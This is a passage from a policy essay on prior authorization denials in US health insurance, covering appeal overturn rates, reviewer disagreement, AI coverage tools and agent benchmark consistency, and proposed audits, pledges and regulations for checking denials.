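| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for either kind of hospital. But patients appealed a smaller share of nursing facility denials, so known reversals make up a fairly similar share of all denials in each of the three settings.

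An overturn rate of 95 percent is still hard to reconcile with a careful first review. Either reviewers often refused care that met the criteria, or they often decided without information that the doctor could supply a few days later, or insurers reversed denials to avoid an independent review. In all three cases the patient has to wait, and KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

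naviHealth handled half of all the nursing facility requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when insurers did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth, its parent company, reversed 99.7 percent of its own appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization reviews in May 2023. If so, its results a year later reflect naviHealth's people and procedures rather than that forecast.

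HHS OIG also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests from nursing home residents and 11 percent of requests from everyone else. The difference might have a medical reason, since residents already receive some care where they live. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out whether it does.

Insurers' representatives replied that the data were old and incomplete. The Better Medicare Alliance told MedCity News (2026) that plans had since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. AHIP, formerly America's Health Insurance Plans, said the reports ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. That variation could justify a strict first review, but it does not explain why insurers reversed nearly every nursing facility denial that someone challenged.

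### What independent reviewers decide

A reversal by an external reviewer is better evidence of a wrongful denial than a reversal by the insurer, because an insurer may concede an appeal for tactical reasons.

In New York, external reviewers overturned 38 percent of the denials they reviewed in 2019 and almost 53 percent in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a JAMA study of about 51,000 cases. Overturn rates ranged from about 36 percent at one insurer to 85 percent at another, and exceeded 78 percent for home healthcare. The rise could mean that insurers' decisions got worse or that patients and doctors got better at appealing. The researchers did not investigate the causes, and their data did not cover all denials in the state.

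California's health plans must authorise denied care if an independent reviewer decides for the patient, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*. Gartner (2025) notes in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* that reviewers there overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials of the hepatitis C drug Harvoni in state-regulated commercial plans. So many reversals for one drug most likely result from a coverage criterion that outside doctors reject, rather than from careless mistakes in individual cases.

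The results are very different in California's separate review system for injured workers, where reviewers overturned only 10.2 percent of treatment denials in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026). They issued 152,351 decisions that year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026).

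Insurers of injured workers and New York's health insurers cover different treatments and apply different rules, so their overturn rates don't show that the former are five times as accurate. If injured workers appeal more routinely, more weak cases will reach the reviewers, and the overturn rate will be lower even if the original decisions are no better.

### How often reviewers disagree

A denial can be hard to classify as right or wrong because competent reviewers may disagree about it. No published study seems to measure how often clinicians disagree about medical necessity when they review the same insurance file, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of medical judgment.

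*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* reports on 30 physicians who rated 319 cases for adverse events, meaning harm from medical care. It measures agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a typical pair of these physicians, kappa was only 0.26. If two insurance reviewers each denied half of the same cases, they would agree on 50 percent by chance and on 63 percent with a kappa of 0.26. The physicians' experience did not explain their ratings, so hiring reviewers with more experience might not help much.

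Experts can agree much more often when written criteria settle the question. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, five experts assessed the same 20 cases of diabetic foot disease. They agreed on every patient's risk category. But when they chose among four referral options, they were unanimous in only 11 cases and split three to two in five others. On average, two experts chose the same option 77 percent of the time.

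Something similar probably happens in coverage review. Two clinicians should agree on whether a stroke patient had therapy five days a week, but they may well disagree on whether his home is "safe". This also makes the appeal figures harder to interpret, since some denials will be reversed only because a different person read the file.

### Why insurers' denial rates differ

People in different plans face very different odds of a denial. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, three times the rate at Elevance. However, insurers also differ in how many services need approval. Multiplying KFF's denial rates by its figures for requests per enrollee gives a different picture:

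| Insurer | Requests per enrollee | Share denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth, Humana and Elevance issued almost the same number of denials per enrollee. Elevance's denial rate may be low only because it asks doctors to seek approval for more services that it nearly always approves. Centene stands out on both denial rate and denials per enrollee. It also reversed 95.5 percent of its appealed denials, the highest share of any insurer KFF compared.

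Comparisons of claims for care already given have similar problems. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, insurers' denial rates for in-network claims ranged from 3 to 36 percent. Reversals can also change which type of plan has the higher denial rate. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5 percent of claims for professional services, compared with 7.8 percent for commercial plans. After reversals, the rates were 4.1 and 4.2 percent. For inpatient care, though, the Medicare Advantage rate after reversals was still twice the commercial rate, at 8.3 percent compared with 4.1 percent.

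Comparing insurers on one type of care is more informative. Among the 19 companies in the 2026 reports, denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, and overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 percent. Differences between patients could explain some of this variation, but probably not all of it.

Some of the apparent inconsistency between payers may also have come from doctors' offices failing to supply what each payer wanted. In the radiation oncology study, seven payers' denial rates ranged from 3.9 to 21.2 percent before doctors used the submission tool, and from 1.5 to 6.3 percent afterwards.

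### Does a model give the same answer twice?

A generative model can reach different decisions on the same case, although software could in principle avoid the disagreements that occur between human reviewers. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated health insurance work. In 25 of the tasks, the agent acted as the insurer. It had to receive a request, check the plan's policy, pass the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. Each agent attempted each task three times.

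| Model | Succeeded all three times | Succeeded once or twice | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 tasks | 9 tasks | 13 tasks |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 tasks | 1 task | 14 tasks |

The two models each completed about the same number of tasks at least once, but GPT-5.5 was far less reliable. On nine of the 25 tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. An insurer that tested each model once per task would have measured success rates of roughly 32 and 41 percent and missed most of the difference in consistency.

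An agent failed if it made a serious mistake anywhere in the workflow, so these results do not measure how often a model's coverage decision changes from one attempt to the next. An agent could reach the right decision and still fail because of a faulty review note. It could also fail three times by issuing the same wrong decision each time.

Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better, but an upgrade does not guarantee more consistent results. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, in different agent software. In three attempts at each insurer task, it succeeded at least once on eight tasks but all three times on only one. The software rather than the model may have caused this, but an insurer would have to retest the whole system after changing either.

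### Would AI make decisions more uniform?

There is a good case that AI could make denials more accurate and consistent, since human reviewers differ from one another and overlook documents, while an insurer can apply one fixed set of rules to every patient. Mello and colleagues add that AI could help doctors submit complete requests and help insurers explain their reasons for a denial. More complete requests would reduce differences caused by paperwork, as the radiation oncology tool apparently did.

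Whether a model trained on past denials repeats their errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose ten reviewers decide cases in which the patient has stairs at home, and each overlooks the stairs in one case out of ten. Nine in ten decisions are still right, so a model that has the relevant facts can learn that stairs matter, and it may then be more accurate than any of the reviewers. But if all ten mistakenly require an X-ray before an MRI, their past decisions all reflect the same mistake, and the model will learn it and apply it more uniformly than they did.

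The inspector general's 2022 audit found that some wrongful denials came from overlooking a document in the file and others from an insurer's own restrictive criteria, which were one of the two common causes of wrongful prior authorization denials. A model might reduce the denials caused by overlooked documents, but it would probably preserve those caused by restrictive criteria.

Appeals could correct only some of the training data. In the scenario where a tenth of the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, 18 percent of all denials would be wrong, and patients would have won reversals of only about half of those. A developer who relabelled every reversed denial as an approval would still be training the model to treat the other half of the wrongful denials as correct.

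Tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed could make this worse. Mello and colleagues warn that such tools may learn from an insurer's past behavior, which gives the insurer a perverse incentive to keep denying requests. If an insurer has rarely reversed its denials of a treatment, the tool will rate new appeals as unlikely to succeed, and a hospital that relies on the rating may stop filing them, whether or not the denials are correct.

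## How could the two checks be combined?

A clinician sees one file at a time, and an auditor usually finds a pattern too late to help the patients in it. Using both checks can address these limits only if the clinician and the auditor share what they learn. Someone has to collect the clinician's reasons for overruling the tool, or the auditor cannot learn from them. If the auditor's findings never reach the clinician, she will keep trusting summaries that omit details such as the stairs in a patient's home.

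Six designs would help each check supply what the other lacks:

| Design | Blind spot it removes | Main cost | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides before seeing the tool's answer | The answer sways her | Somewhat more time per file | Medical diagnosis |
| She reads complex files without an AI summary | The summary omits a fact | Much more reading | No published comparison in coverage review |
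| Her queue contains test cases with known answers | Nobody knows how many wrong proposals she catches | Preparing realistic files | Airport baggage screening |
| Someone who knows neither earlier decision rereads a random sample of denials | The tool and the clinician make the same mistake | Experts' time and full records | Partly, in federal audits of Medicare Advantage |
| Reversals on appeal go to the auditor | The file lacks a fact that the patient knows | Staff time and reopened cases | No published example in coverage review |
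| A set error rate stops the tool | A finding leads to no repair | Backlogs while the tool is off | One insurer retrains its model below a set accuracy |

### Making the clinician's judgment independent

To keep the tool from swaying the clinician, a plan can hide the tool's recommendation, forecast and summary until she has read the file and recorded her decision and reason. If she would approve the request, the plan approves it. If she would deny it and the tool also recommends denial, the plan denies it. If she would deny it but the tool does not recommend denial, a colleague reviews the case. For our stroke patient, she would have to decide whether he is safe at home before she saw anything about day 17.

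Hiding the tool's recommendation achieves nothing if every file in her queue is a proposed denial, because she already knows what the tool recommended. The plan would also have to include requests that the tool approved. It can approve those immediately and put copies in the queue, so that nobody waits. In the earlier example, adding 500 copies to the month's 1,500 proposed denials would increase the reading by a third, but the plan would also learn how often the tool wrongly approves requests.

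In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found that radiologists who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output spent no more time on their cases, but rated its advice less useful.

A randomized trial suggests that having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice may make them less accurate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians up to six diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who could use it from the start scored 85 percent, and those who first answered alone scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used the AI from the start did 8.9 percent better (95 percent interval 1.1 to 16). The AI's advice in this trial was mostly good, and on its own it scored at least as well as either group. In the mammogram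 experiment, by contrast, wrong suggestions made readers much less accurate.

Proposed denials probably deserve the more suspicious treatment, since a fifth of them are wrong in our example.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answers can influence the AI. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering those answers, but its output still appeared to move towards them. An insurer should therefore run the tool and store its output before the clinician enters anything, or the two judgments will agree more often than they would if made independently.

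Mello and colleagues propose that professionals assess complex requests without an AI-written summary, but this requires a definition of "complex". If the tool sorts the requests, it may classify a file it has misread as simple. Treating every proposed denial as complex avoids this. Reviewing 1,500 files a month at 20 minutes each takes 500 hours, the work of a little over three full-time reviewers. A search function would save some of that time while letting reviewers choose what to read first.

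A reviewer may lose little accuracy by working without the AI's help. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar concluded from their radiology experiment that the best arrangement assigns each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the rest to people. They would still show people the AI's prediction, but the extra benefit was negligible, and people made less effort when the prediction was confident. Both experiments took place outside insurance and tested predictions, not summaries. Summaries also save reading time, which insurers will be reluctant to give up.

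### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Reviewers who can't see the tool's answer may still not read as far as page 40. An insurer can check whether they read that far by adding files with known answers to their queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The insurer could use old denials that it reversed on appeal, with the names changed, as long as the original file already contained the deciding fact. It would also have to include some correct denials and make sure that no decision on a test file is sent to a patient.

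The planted errors measure the catch rate c directly. If reviewers catch 60 percent of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 240 planted errors over a year, it falls to about 6 points. The planted correct denials measure f, the share of correct proposals that reviewers overturn.

With both figures, the plan can also work out e, the share of the tool's proposed denials that are wrong. Rearranging the earlier formula for the override rate, which we can call o, gives

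e = (o − f) ÷ (c − f).

Two of the plans in the earlier example had override rates of 5.6 and 5.5 percent. Suppose planted cases show that f is 2 percent in both, and that c is 20 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second. The formula then gives a true error rate of 20 percent for the first plan's tool and 4 percent for the second's.

When reviewers catch few errors, a small change in f can change the estimate a lot. If f in the weaker plan were 4 percent instead of 2, the same override rate would imply that 10 percent of the proposals were wrong, not 20. The formula also fails if reviewers overturn denials at random, because c and f are then equal, but the planted cases will already have revealed the problem. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

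Planted cases also give reviewers a reason to keep reading when the tool rarely makes real errors, because the plan can hold the number of planted errors constant. If a physician signs fifty denials a day without opening them, and one of the fifty is a planted error, her employer will find out within a week that she isn't reading them. But an employer that is satisfied with her signature alone has no reason to run the test, so a regulator might have to supply the planted cases.

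### Rereading denials, learning from appeals and stopping the tool

Planted cases can reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, while a random sample of real denials can reveal others. A reviewer who knows neither the tool's proposal nor the clinician's decision reads each full record and decides the case afresh. The sample also has to include approvals, because otherwise the reviewer would know that every request was denied, as the inspector general's reviewers knew in the 2022 audit. If the reviewer reads the files before the deadline for a decision, the patients in the sample benefit too.

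A regulator can use published figures to decide which insurers' files to sample most heavily. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federally run insurance marketplaces, with wide variation between insurers. The regulator could sensibly start with files from the insurers with the highest denial rates.

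Neither the clinician nor the second reader can discover a fact that nobody wrote down. The patient can, so the auditor should receive every reversal on appeal, with the reason for it:

- The original file contained the fact, so the reviewer or the summary missed it.
- The patient or doctor supplied something new, so the plan should have asked for it.
- The plan's criteria were stricter than the coverage rules allow, so other patients probably received the same wrong answer.

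Each time an appeal overturns a denial, the plan can search for similar denials that nobody appealed and reopen them, so one patient's appeal can help others. Reversals are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how many there are.

Ziegler, in *AI-Generated Denials*, would put more weight on appeals than on the initial review. She argues that the rules for Medicare Advantage overemphasise procedure before the decision, and that the government should demand more data from insurers and make appeals easier, with more specific denial letters and help from outside organisations. But an insurer judging an appeal itself may repeat its mistake, and a later appeal may come too late, as her opening example illustrates. Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, allegedly could not eat solid food or walk unaided when the company stopped paying for her nursing stay after ten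 days. She appealed at once and lost a day later. Three days after going home, she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed. One reply is that the initial review would not have protected her either unless someone had an incentive to improve it, which outcome data might provide.

An insurer may still learn of a fault and carry on. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, removes that choice. For example, a regulator could require the plan to withdraw the tool's recommendations if ten or more of 100 randomly chosen proposals turn out to be wrong. If 4 percent of the tool's proposals are wrong, the chance that the rule will stop it is less than 1 percent. If 10 percent are wrong, the chance is about even, and if 20 percent are wrong, it is more than 99 percent. The sample should be drawn from all the denials the tool proposed, including those that clinicians overturned, because their corrections can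 otherwise hide the tool's errors.

Stopping the whole tool could hurt patients, because people would also have to read the 8,500 requests a month that it approves in our example. A better rule would withdraw only the proposed denials and leave the automatic approvals running, as long as the approvals had passed their own check.

### The insurers' pledge and what came of it

Insurers and the companies that sell them software say the main safeguard is already in place. In June 2025, 58 insurers made a six-part pledge on prior authorization that applies to plans covering nearly eight in ten Americans (CMS, 2025). One part concerns human review, and AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade group, described it as "a standard already in place".

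A year later, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) reported to state regulators. Their slides, *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), place this commitment under a heading that includes the words "AI Limited to Approvals". The commitment itself is that a licensed and qualified clinician will review every denial based on medical necessity. It does not mention AI, so a tool that recommends denial to a clinician would be consistent with the commitment even though it would contradict the heading.

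Under the pledge, insurers also aim to give at least 80 percent of approvals in real time by 2027 when the doctor submits the request electronically with all the necessary documents. The target is 80 percent of approvals, not of all requests, so a plan that approved 60 out of 100 such requests would need to answer only 48 at once. Limiting the target to approvals is reasonable, since an instant denial would be alarming, but it leaves out the other 52 requests. The target also excludes requests made by phone, fax or paper. Sausser and Rayasam quote a Medicare official who said in 2025 that these still accounted for more than half of prior authorizations.

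AHIP (2026) estimates that insurers will require 11 percent fewer prior authorizations this year. The American Medical Association replied that physicians still complete 39 requests a week (Myshko, 2026, *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization*). By April, eight insurers had declined to sign the update on the new electronic standards, though one of them, EmblemHealth, later said it would. In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and two other employers agreed to similar reforms (LaPointe, 2026, *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). Their promise matters because most state insurance laws do not apply to self-funded plans.

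None of this shows how well clinicians review denials. The June slides describe progress on reducing requests, continuity when patients change plans, and clearer letters, but they only restate the promise about medical review.

### When a tool only approves or refers

In the simplest version of the design insurers favour, an AI tool approves common, inexpensive requests and sends everything else to a nurse. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (NAIC Consumer Representatives, 2024) describes such a tool, which cannot deny requests.

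Automatic approval of clear requests has strong arguments in its favor. Brian Covino, chief medical officer of the vendor Cohere Health, told Medical Economics (*'AI is never used to deny care'*, 2026) that 85 to 90 percent of requests are often complete and appropriate, and that doctors get an approval for these within about a minute. The company's software also flags missing documents to the doctor's office immediately, which he says has cut such problems by 30 to 40 percent. Deadlines are now shorter, at seven days instead of fourteen in Medicare and three in many commercial plans, and reviewers could hardly meet them if they read every request. These are a vendor's own figures, but the basic argument is sound, and it fits what Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found about automating cases in which the AI is confident.

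The tool can still harm patients through the requests it refers. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 900 of whom meet the criteria. The tool refers every patient who does not qualify, along with 10 percent of the qualifying patients in group A and 30 percent of those in group B. One reviewer handles all the referrals. She correctly denies the patients who do not qualify and wrongly denies one in ten of those who do, in both groups.

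| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying patients approved at once | 810 | 630 |
| Qualifying patients referred | 90 | 270 |
| Qualifying patients wrongly denied | 9 | 27 |
| Denials as a share of referred requests | 57% | 34% |
| Denials as a share of all requests | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Group B has three times as many wrongful denials as group A, although the tool denied nobody and the reviewer treated both groups alike. Another 243 people in group B wait for an approval they should have received immediately, compared with 81 in group A. Some of them may never get it, because a doctor's office may give up when the insurer holds a request and asks for more information. *CHI-Bench* (2026) simulates an insurer's workflow in which a nurse can hold a referred request in this way, approve it or pass it to a physician.

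Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. In selective classification, a model answers only when it is confident and leaves the other cases to people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that this practice can widen differences in accuracy between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be least certain about groups that are under-represented in their data. A coverage tool might therefore send a larger share of cases to human reviewers when the patient has a rare disease or the clinic writes its notes in an unusual way.

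The clinician would not notice, because she never sees the requests that the tool approved. Comparing denial rates among referred requests could easily mislead an auditor, because the reviewer would appear more lenient with group B. Comparing overall denial rates would help little, since they differ by less than two percentage points. A blind rereading of denials would do better, since 21 percent of group B's denials are wrong, compared with 8 percent of group A's.

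The cheapest test, which needs no experts, is for the auditor to calculate the share of each group's approvals that came only after a referral. That share is 9 percent in group A and 28 percent in group B. A difference in how complete the requests were might explain some of the gap, but the plan would at least know where to investigate. Anterior's audit similarly counted the requests that the company's tool escalated and nurses approved.

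A tool that learns from reviewers may narrow or preserve the gap. NAIC Consumer Representatives describe a model that starts approving a type of request once nurses have approved nearly all such referrals. This would help group B if the nurses were right, but if they kept making the same mistake, the model would continue to refer those patients.

Mello and colleagues would go further than the pledge and require insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. Regulators can compare the attestation with the software's logs, which partly answers the objection that it is just another unverifiable promise. Banning AI summaries could slow the cases in which patients are already waiting, although automatic approvals would give reviewers more time for those harder files. The proposal's main gap, shown in the table, is that a tool limited to approvals can still choose badly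 which patients to refer for review.

### Accrediting reviewers or regulating the tools

NAIRO (2026), the association of companies that sell independent medical reviews to insurers and regulators, insists that a qualified human make the final determination in every independent review. It also wants its members to meet recognised standards such as those of the accreditation body URAC, to document each case, including the reviewer's authority to override the AI, and to train reviewers to question the AI's output.

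NAIRO's members would profit from a rule that every determination needs a human reviewer, but that does not make the rule wrong, and the records they propose are what an auditor needs. The more serious objection is that accreditation tends to examine procedures. A reviewer with the right training and paperwork can still miss most of the tool's errors, especially since NAIRO would let AI prepare a "first-pass synthesis" of the file. An accreditor could address this by requiring each company to report its results on planted cases.

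In a 2025 article, Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should vet coverage algorithms before insurers use them and monitor them afterwards, as it does with some medical software (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*). She concedes in her slides (*AI & Health Insurance*) that coverage software may not count as a medical device, because insurers use it outside clinical care and it only assists with a payment decision. She responds that the FDA could interpret the software's intended use more broadly, or Congress could change the definition of a medical device.

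*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a proposal Oliva has since made for state regulation. Specialised state offices would have to validate each algorithm before its vendor could sell it, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Patients could sue. The duties would fall on vendors instead of health plans, so the law might escape the federal rule that shields self-funded employer plans from state regulation. Oliva admits that courts could disagree, but even then the law would cover most other plans. She rejects the complaint that validation would stifle innovation, calling it "a regulatory success" if validation makes a clinically unsound algorithm unprofitable.

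More seriously, validation can miss harm that comes from how an insurer uses a tool. A tool that forecasts nursing stays could pass every test before sale and still deprive patients of care if managers disciplined staff who departed from its forecasts, as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege. Monitoring after the sale could catch this, but only if it covered the insurer's decisions as well as the vendor's software. Validation also has to keep up with tools that change every few weeks.

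### The incentive to deny

Some critics think all of these proposals miss the main problem, which is that an insurer keeps the money when it refuses to pay. Sabrina Corlette, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Sausser and Rayasam that without clear rules and mandates, insurers will do what makes financial sense for them. Reviewers feel the same pressure, and Stanford Health Policy lists a lack of incentives, time and expertise among the reasons they may fail to correct AI.

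Insurers reply that somebody has to refuse wasteful care. Thornton (2026), in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, says that experts consider up to a quarter of American health care wasteful or even harmful, and that premiums would rise 5 percent a year without prior authorization. Oliva agrees that doctors and hospitals can have a financial reason to provide too much care. This is a good argument for reviewing requests, but it does not justify refusing care that meets the criteria, and money saved by such refusals should not count as a reduction in waste.

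Neither check changes the incentive by itself, but an audit could if penalties depended on its results. Suppose a plan issues 10,000 denials a year, saving $1,000 on each, and a blind rereading of 250 finds 13 percent of them wrong. If the plan repays only the errors in the sample, it loses about $33,000 and keeps about $1.3 million from the other wrongful denials. If it has to pay for all of the estimated 1,300 wrongful denials that year, it gains nothing from them on average. The sample has a margin of error of about four points, so the plan would dispute the bill, and a cautious regulator might charge for 9 percent instead of 13. The regulator would also have to audit approvals, or the plan could avoid the penalty by approving everything and passing the cost on in premiums.
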